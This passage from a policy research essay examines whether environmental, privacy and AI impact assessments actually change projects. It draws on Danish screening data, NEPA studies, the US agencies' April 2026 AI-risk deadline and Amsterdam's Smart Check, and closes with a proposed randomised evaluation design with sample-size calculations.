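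Changing a project did not always avoid a full assessment. Thirteen of the 98 projects needed one, and nine of those had changed first. The sample probably includes too many projects that needed a full assessment, since counties required one for only 3% to 5% of the livestock projects they screened. Among the 85 projects that avoided one, 35 (41%) had changed. The true share may be higher, because the interviews often took place more than a year after the decision, and farmers may have forgotten a change of crops or not thought of it as a change to the project.

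The table compares screening with the 36 full assessments in the same evaluation.

| | Screening | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases studied | 98 | 36 |
| Projects that changed | 44 (45%) | 33 (92%) |
| Size of the changes | Mostly small; applicants dropped two projects | 27 minor, 4 considerable, 2 radical |
| Number in Denmark | 2,000–2,500 a year | 63 begun in 2001 |

All six of the larger changes were to infrastructure. Billund Airport had applied to build a second runway. During the first round of public comment, people objected that its flight paths would bring noise to densely populated areas. The counties studied the noise further, and politicians then chose to adapt the existing runway, have planes turn away from the town after take-off, and limit the noisiest aircraft at night. This saved 350 million kroner and spared some valuable natural areas. In the other radical case,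 a double pipeline under the sea replaced a planned underground gas store near Tønder.

### Comparing the first proposal with the final decision

In the United States, a full environmental impact statement for a large project normally describes what the sponsor proposed, which alternative the agency preferred in the draft and final versions, and what the agency eventually approved. Researchers can compare the number of wells, the length of roads or the area of disturbed land at each stage.

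Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared proposed and approved oil and gas projects in four western states. The environmental impact statements predicted substantially less environmental harm from the approved projects than from the original proposals. Most of the reduction came between the draft and final statements, when agencies consider comments from the public and other agencies. Statements that compared more alternatives also led to larger reductions. Ruple and Capone accept that other laws, prices and new technology may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it.

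Ginger and Mohai had reached the opposite conclusion in 1993. They examined several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had little effect on agencies' decisions. Emerson and colleagues put Ruple and Capone's sample at only 16 statements. They suggest that the results differ because Congress makes the final decision about wilderness, whereas the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also decides whether to approve the project. An assessment may have more influence when the organization that writes it can also act on it.

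A sponsor can also inflate the apparent reduction by proposing more than it wants. If a company needs 800 wells, proposes 1,000 and gets approval for 800, the statement will show a 20% reduction even though the company gave up nothing it needed. The link with alternatives is also open to doubt, because agencies may study more options for controversial projects, which would face more pressure to shrink anyway.

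Ruple and Capone, in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, looked at sixteen environmental impact statements for revised land-use plans from 2004 to 2014. The new plans placed significantly more protective conditions on the use of land, while jobs and the pace of drilling rose slightly but not significantly. With only sixteen plans, the study could easily have missed a moderate economic cost. It also found that rushed drafts were more likely to need a supplement, which added far more time than rushing had saved.

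British results are more modest. *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997) studied forty cases and described the effect as gradual rather than revolutionary. A wider review, *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), found that assessment played a limited role in both project design and approval decisions. Its main explanation is that organisations often add the findings to an otherwise unchanged decision process. Even in the Netherlands, whose system was comparatively advanced, some researchers thought confusion about the purpose of assessment limited its effect more than weak laws or poor practice did.

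### Comparing predictions with results

An audit published in 1987 compared 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements with what happened after the projects were completed. It found few clear errors and even fewer effects that nobody had anticipated. But only 30% of the forecasts were close to the result without any qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague, in the way that a forecast of "some increase in traffic" would be correct whether the increase was small or large.

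*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. Auditors could check only 488 of them, of which 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly so. Across all 865 predictions, the share that were accurate or nearly so could be anywhere from 44%, if all the unchecked predictions were wrong, to 88%, if they were all right.

These audits test how far a decision-maker can rely on an assessment, but they can't show whether the assessment changed the decision. An assessment might correctly predict that a road will ruin a marsh, and the agency might build the road anyway. Another might predict serious noise and turn out to be wrong because the developer read it and added a barrier. The second assessment did more good but would score worse in an audit.

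### Which kinds of change are common

The table sorts the changes by type. The frequencies are rough, because researchers counted changes differently and most of the detail comes from Denmark.

| Kind of change | How common | Danish example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or withdrawal | Rare | Applicants dropped two of the 98 screened projects |
| Relocation | Fairly common for farms and roads | Farmers moved buildings and road builders changed routes |
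| Added mitigation | Common in full assessments | Counties attached conditions to the final permission |
| Earlier redesign | Common | About half of the projects with a full assessment changed before the application |
| Learning | Plausible, but seldom measured | Consultants began to design farms around counties' usual demands |

Refusals are rare partly because the law permits harmful projects. One Danish county allowed a farm to expand despite concluding that this would eventually endanger the water supply of a town of 5,000 people. But counties could sometimes block a project. For example, Funen County refused to prepare the planning document that a pig farm needed, and the national appeals board upheld the refusal.

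Added mitigation is easier to count than to verify. Most of the measures in the Danish permissions treated pollution after it arose, and few prevented it. According to Tinker (2005), people in Britain often see the mitigation in a statement as non-binding proposals, so an authority has to turn it into conditions and enforce them. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* also called for verifying the actions that American agencies agree to take. As with mitigated findings, counting promised measures overstates the benefit if developers don't carry them out.

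The learning that comes from assessment could matter more than its effect on any single project. Cashmore and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that assessment gradually changes how officials, companies and scientists work. The Danish evaluation contains some evidence for this. About a third of the county officials interviewed about screening had noticed more farm projects being changed before the application, because consultants had learned what the counties would ask for. This learning also makes the duty look less useful over time, since a project that is already well designed when it is submitted needs few recorded changes.

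### Which studies can show cause and effect

Surveys of practitioners can show how an assessment changed a decision, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Comparing the first proposal with the final decision gives better evidence, provided that researchers rule out changes caused by other laws and proposals padded to leave room for concessions. Audits of whether an assessment's predictions came true don't show whether the assessment changed the decision.

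Comparing projects in different tiers can mislead, because officials help to choose the tier. Capone and Ruple (2017), in *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions*, designed such a comparison for 189 oil and gas decisions, measuring harm by the area of ground each project initially disturbed. Field offices often wrote an environmental assessment for a controversial project, or one that might seriously affect wildlife, even when they could have used an exclusion. If the assessed projects started out more harmful, they could end up disturbing as much land as the excluded ones even though the assessments had reduced the disturbance.

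Thresholds can provide better evidence. In Denmark, a pig farm with more than 250 animal units always needed a full assessment, and many farmers applied for exactly 249, which is hard to explain except as a response to the rule. But because farmers chose which side of the threshold to be on, researchers can't measure the assessment's effect simply by comparing farms above and below it.

A change in the law can solve that problem. doi.dk's *New rules give Energinet greater flexibility in environmental screening* (2026) reports that on 1 January 2026 Denmark relaxed environmental screening for buried power cables and high-voltage stations but kept overhead lines under the environmental assessment law. Suppose the share of cable projects rerouted to protect a habitat falls from 30% to 12% under the new rules, while the share for overhead lines falls from 40% to 38%. The fall of 2 percentage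 points for overhead lines is unrelated to the reform, so about 16 points of the 18-point fall for cables are probably due to the reform. The estimate would be wrong if something else had affected only cables.

Larger samples would help too. Suppose statements reduce the land that projects disturb by an average of 10%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 16 statements, the standard error is 30 ÷ √16, or 7.5 points, so the researchers could not confidently rule out an average effect of zero. With 1,000 statements, the standard error would be just under one point.

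Emerson and colleagues expect machine learning and large databases to make such studies feasible. Much of the large-scale work so far has measured other things. Zapatka and Landau studied tiers and timing, and in 2023 Struthers and colleagues used more than ten years of Forest Service data to study how long projects take. To measure change, software would have to extract the same quantity, such as acres disturbed, from the proposal, the draft and the final decision, and people would have to check a sample. This method would still miss any changes made before the first document.

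### Small changes at high cost

Much in these studies supports the sceptics. Three-quarters of the Danish full assessments led only to minor changes, and one county official guessed that projects became perhaps 10% or 20% better. The process took 22 months on average and 25 months for farms, yet none of the 13 farm projects changed in a major way and two did not change at all. One official said that full assessments of farms achieved relatively little for the work involved.

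The infrastructure cases suggest the opposite. A fairly simple Danish assessment could easily cost the applicant more than 100,000 kroner, but the saving at Billund would pay for 3,500 assessments at 100,000 kroner each. The airport might have found the cheaper option without an assessment, and its own assessment surely cost far more than a simple one. Still, a few large changes may provide much of the benefit, which an average over all projects would not show.

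Sceptics may also overstate how much the reviews delay projects. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”* summarises more than 40 documents and argues that most delays have causes outside the review, such as tight budgets and poor coordination. Struthers and colleagues, whom it cites, found that environmental assessments and statements take up about a fifth of the time planned for carrying out Forest Service projects. However, the Center is an advocacy group that opposes weakening the reviews, and a fifth of a long project can still be a year or more.

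Supporters also reply that most of the benefit comes before the document exists. The Danish figures support this if changes are simply counted. About half of the changes linked to screening came before the application, and about half of the full assessments had at least some changes before that point. The claim is weaker when the size of the changes is considered. The decision to drop Billund's second runway came after public comment and further study, and the American oil and gas projects improved most after the draft statement was public. Early redesign seems to produce many small improvements, but large ones tend to need the full process.

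### Whether the document, the screening or the threat causes change

In Denmark, projects were about twice as likely to change during a full assessment as during a screening, but far more projects were screened. If 41% of 2,000 screened projects changed, that would be 820 projects a year. If 92% of the 63 full assessments begun in 2001 led to changes, that would be 58. For the two tiers to do equal good, the average change from a full assessment would have to do about 14 times as much good as the average change from a screening. Nobody has measured how much good either kind of change does. Most of the county officials thought the full process gave them better opportunities to change a project, but one argued that screening achieved more in total because so many projects were screened.

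The screening documents themselves can't explain much of this. Of the 96 decisions that Christensen and colleagues read, 64% contained no assessment of the project's potential effects, and only 7% included a calculation. More than half were shorter than two pages. Much of the pressure on developers seems to have come from the prospect of a long, expensive full assessment and from officials who could tell them how to avoid it. About two-thirds of the officials said they deliberately used screening to get projects changed so that a full assessment would be unnecessary.

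The middle and lower tiers therefore depend on the top one. A farmer would have little reason to move a barn to avoid a full assessment if it took only a week. Even a slow and expensive assessment would soon stop being a deterrent if nobody ever had to write one. Screening also takes time. Energinet, the company that runs Denmark's power grid, expects the relaxed rules to save six to twelve months on several projects.

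There is little American evidence on the lower tiers. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny note in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* that earlier scholarship dealt almost exclusively with full statements. An American exclusion may prompt less redesign than a Danish screening, because an official who applies an exclusion may never discuss alternatives with the sponsor. Capone and Ruple warn that approving oil wells one at a time under exclusions can scatter them across the landscape, because nobody plans shared roads and pipelines.

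The threat of a full assessment does little good when farmers stay just below the limit. Ten farms with 249 animal units each around the same lake could together do serious damage. The counties could easily have missed this, since they mentioned cumulative effects in only 17% of the screening decisions, and each time only to state that there were none.

Once a project is in the top tier, the threat of a full assessment can also stop keeping it small. One Danish farmer applied for 247 animal units, just under the limit, but the county required a full assessment anyway because of the farm's location. The farmer then raised the application to 450 units to get better value from the assessment.

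## Checking whether privacy and AI assessments change deployments

Researchers know less about assessments of software than about assessments of farms and airports. The oldest evidence comes from the privacy impact assessments that US agencies have had to write since 2003 before buying or building a computer system that holds personal data. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments applied this duty to the same technology, a radio chip that machines can read without contact.

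### One technology in two departments

The State Department planned a passport with a radio chip that held the owner's photograph and printed details. Its published assessment was about two pages long and did not mention radio chips or the risk that a stranger could read one through a coat pocket. Staff had been discussing that risk since at least January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, months after it finished the assessment.

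The Department of Homeland Security wanted to put chips in a form that foreign visitors carry across land borders. Its two assessments, eight and 33 pages long, described how the data would move and listed each privacy threat with a measure to counter it. The chip would hold only a number linked to a record in the department's database. The department's privacy officer also met with privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns influenced later assessments and the design.

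Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to staffing and organisational structure. Homeland Security's privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, was a respected specialist who reported directly to the secretary and largely kept the White House from editing her office's reports. She hired lawyers and technologists and placed privacy staff inside individual programmes. At State, the senior official responsible for privacy was the head of administration, who had many other duties.

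They also credit an outside committee of privacy and security experts that questioned Homeland Security's officials. But the department named the committee's first members in February 2005, after writing both assessments, so the committee can't explain the assessments' quality. It may have influenced the project later.

Two cases can't settle the question, and Bamberger and Mulligan call their analysis preliminary. Homeland Security was a new department without established habits, and part of the account comes from an interview with Kelly. Its strong privacy office had improved one prominent project, but in the 2006 fiscal year the department still lacked a complete, current assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 16% across the government.

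Both projects changed. After public criticism, State added encryption, a code to lock the chip, and shielding in the passport's cover, and the launch was delayed by a year. Homeland Security abandoned its chips in 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment, and the scrutiny it encouraged, helped expose this flaw. Counting only the privacy features added after publication would probably rank State's assessment higher, because Homeland Security had built some protection into its first design.

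Good practice also depended on who held the job. After Kelly left, the post was vacant for ten months, and her successor had less expertise and weaker ties to privacy specialists outside government. The role's written duties have since narrowed. A directive that took effect in September 2026 requires the privacy officer to ensure that AI "complies" with privacy protections, where the previous version required that it "does not erode" them, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The directive also lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. Critics object that waivers require no independent review and never expire.

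Compliance with the privacy duty has remained inconsistent elsewhere. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, told the White House that over a decade it had found many failures to complete required assessments, including at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Postal Service.

### The deadline of April 2026

Federal AI policy provides the best recent test. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI, or safely stop that use. The practices include testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the existing process. It must also include comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

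Unlike NEPA, this policy can require an agency to act on its findings, because an agency that can't adequately reduce the risk of a high-impact tool is supposed to stop using it.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in agencies' 2025 AI inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. None of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop reported in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs taken by agents, although it had not finished the assessment or identified the app's potential impacts.

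For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their posted inventories.

| Agency | What it did | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses | Moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Listed one high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents |
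| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Had not finished the monitoring rules or independent review for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact | Both were Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |

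The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not answer. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known about the deadline for a year. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use, but its inventory did not list risk levels, so outsiders could not check which uses the rules covered.

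Some of the relabelling may have been correct. A general office assistant such as Copilot is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, and the Energy Department may have been too cautious at first. But the new label also removed the duty to meet the minimum practices. To judge whether the department was correcting a mistake or avoiding that duty, an outsider would need to know how staff used the tools.

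The only waiver found was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, which suggests that officials were unsure how the rules worked. Instead of using waivers, agencies evidently dealt with the deadline by completing the forms, changing a label, returning a use to an earlier stage or saying nothing.

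### What happened after April

Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses and retired four uses of AI, three of them high-impact. One of the four was ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated immigrants outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Another was a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that ICE had introduced only in January.

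Some of the other changes removed information. ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, although it had been operating since September 2025, and deleted every entry about its safeguards. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity app for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed. The department did explain one downgrade, writing that a visa database served only as an advanced search function.

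The update also showed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The department also reclassified an airport security tool as high-impact, and outsiders learned of both only because the department had to publish its inventory.

A complete inventory can reveal little about how well a tool works. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in February GAO found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory, but the entries gave little detail about how immigration enforcement tools performed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are more critical, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE failed to meet even the administration's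 own minimal standards.

Agencies can fail to list a risky use at all. In April, the Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September, its inspector general reported that an unlisted pilot, which used Palantir's software to look for fraud in pandemic loans, probably met the definition of high-impact, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, but they accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

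Safeguards can also weaken after an agency documents them. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an Agriculture Department IT official no longer thought the department had the staff to keep a person involved. If that applied to a high-impact tool, a statement about human oversight that was true in April could be false by October.

### What the deadline probably caused

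OMB's deadline almost certainly caused a good deal of paperwork. Veterans Affairs added exactly the fields OMB required around that date, and 90 entries gained the same nine answers at once.

The evidence that the deadline changed the systems themselves is much weaker. Agencies routinely retire software, and FedScoop reported that about 9% of all uses in the 2025 inventory had already been retired. Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses, about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 9% includes low-risk uses, but retirements are common enough that a few near a deadline are weak evidence that the deadline caused them. Homeland Security gave no reason for ending the Hurricane Score, though Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool hadn't helped as intended.

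The deadline could also have had effects that these records don't show. An agency might have fixed a tool while testing it, or dropped a planned tool before listing it in the inventory. Some improvements may have come earlier, because the Biden administration had set a similar deadline of 1 December 2024. Biometric Update reported that agencies could ask for extensions, so some probably did the work in 2024 and others put it off.

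Researchers could learn more from the existing inventories by following every use that was high-impact in January 2026, including those agencies later relabelled. They could then compare how many uses agencies retired from this group and from the lower-risk group in the year before the deadline and the year after. This requires a permanent identification number for each use, which some agencies don't provide. The older inventories are also unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 it examined.

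Even perfect inventories would not show what an assessment changed, because OMB's AI memorandum doesn't require agencies to record such changes. OMB's 2003 guidance on privacy impact assessments (PIAs) required agencies to identify the choices they had made "as a result of performing the PIA". The State Department's two-page document left out most of the required content, so someone also has to check that agencies provide it.

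### Canada, Britain and the Netherlands

By the spring of 2024, Canadian departments had published fewer than 20 algorithmic impact assessments, while researchers at Western University in Ontario had counted 303 automated tools in the federal government. The gap overstates non-compliance, since many of those tools made no decisions about people or were in use before assessments were required. In November 2025 the government published a register of more than 400 AI systems, which should make it easier to work out how many needed an assessment.

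The published assessments can't show whether the duty changed anything, because departments only have to publish the final version of the questionnaire. Publishing the design-stage version too would take almost no extra work and let readers see which answers had changed, though some changes might only be corrections.

In Britain, central government departments must publish a standard record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The government announced in February 2024 that these records would be compulsory, but by January 2025 only 33 were online, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

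In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Registration was not yet a legal requirement, and some of the 433 were still experiments. The court could calculate these percentages because it had surveyed the organisations directly, whereas the register listed only the systems that organisations had chosen to enter.

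The clearest case of an assessment ending a project is Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model the city developed to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers adjusted the training data and the bias shrank. But the city dropped the model after a live pilot in 2023, in which it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

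Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, kept using a tool that looks for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments after its own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It argued that continued use was reasonable and proportionate because a person always made the final decision. The results became public because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained them through a freedom of information request.

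Amsterdam could abandon its model more easily because staff did not yet depend on it and it had failed at its main task, while the British department had a working tool that it believed was saving money. An assessment probably has the best chance of stopping a system during a pilot, so an exemption for pilots should still require the deployer to test for errors and publish the results.

### Designing an evaluation for a new duty

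Legislators who want better evidence have to arrange for it before the duty begins, because the first version of a project is very hard to reconstruct years later. Before starting an assessment, each deployer should file a one-page plan that gives the tool's purpose, the people affected, the settings, the role of staff and the intended safeguards. Because a deployer might exaggerate its plan to claim an improvement later, the plan should match the version for which it requested a budget or invited bids.

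The deployer would then log each change, with the date, the reason and the person who suggested it. Reviewers who don't know whether the law required an assessment would compare the plan with the system in use. They would count a smaller role for the score, a new safeguard or a cancelled project as a real change, but not a new label for the same system.

The regulator also needs a comparison group. It could use a lottery to decide which deployments must be assessed in the first year and which in the second, and require plans from both groups. Because delay leaves people unprotected, tools that could lead to someone losing their liberty or their child should be assessed immediately and excluded from the lottery. A lottery is a fair way to order the rest, since a new regulator seldom has enough staff to start with everyone.

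Suppose 20% of deployments would change substantially within a year without an assessment, and the regulator wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. The number of deployments needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The figure 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. In this example the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 135 deployments in each group. Smaller effects need far larger groups.

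| Outcome | Without assessment | With assessment | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial change to the deployment | 20% | 35% | 135 |
| Substantial change to the deployment | 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| Serious harm | 5% | 3.75% | 4,200 |

The US government's 445 high-impact uses would be enough for the first comparison but not for the others. The last row assumes that assessment prevents a quarter of the harm. A regulator could miss a benefit of that size in any national trial, so it should not conclude from a small study that assessments are useless.

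The calculation also assumes that deployments are independent. If the regulator randomly assigned the duty to whole organisations, it would need more deployments, because tools in the same organisation share managers and habits. With ten deployments per organisation and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the total would rise from 270 to about 513, spread over about 51 organisations. Assigning the duty to whole organisations would work badly in the US government, where Veterans Affairs alone has about half of the high-impact uses. Randomly assigning it to individual uses within each department would be better, although staff might then apply what they learned from one tool to another and make the duty look less effective than it was.

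If legislators refuse to allow a lottery, researchers can compare deployments just above and just below a numerical threshold. They should group deployments by the size each one reported before the threshold was known, because some deployers will later move below it. If the threshold were 3,000 people, researchers would measure the effect on tools used with about that many people. They would learn little about a national benefits system or a small tool in a child protection office.

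The evaluation should include a random sample of excluded deployments and apply the same checks to them as to the others. Regulators also need to look for deployments that are missing from the register. The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, but the $300,000 contract with Palantir appeared in federal contracting documents. Comparing contracts with the register each year would find some of these cases, but not tools that an agency built itself or received for free.

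Harm is the hardest outcome to measure, and complaints and appeals can be misleading. If an assessment prompts an office to tell people that they can appeal, appeals may double even if wrong decisions become rarer. Independent officers could instead re-decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the original results, then compare error rates between the two groups of deployments. Each deployment can supply hundreds of decisions, so this would detect smaller effects than counting harmful deployments. The checks should continue for at least two years because some safeguards will lapse after the assessment ends.
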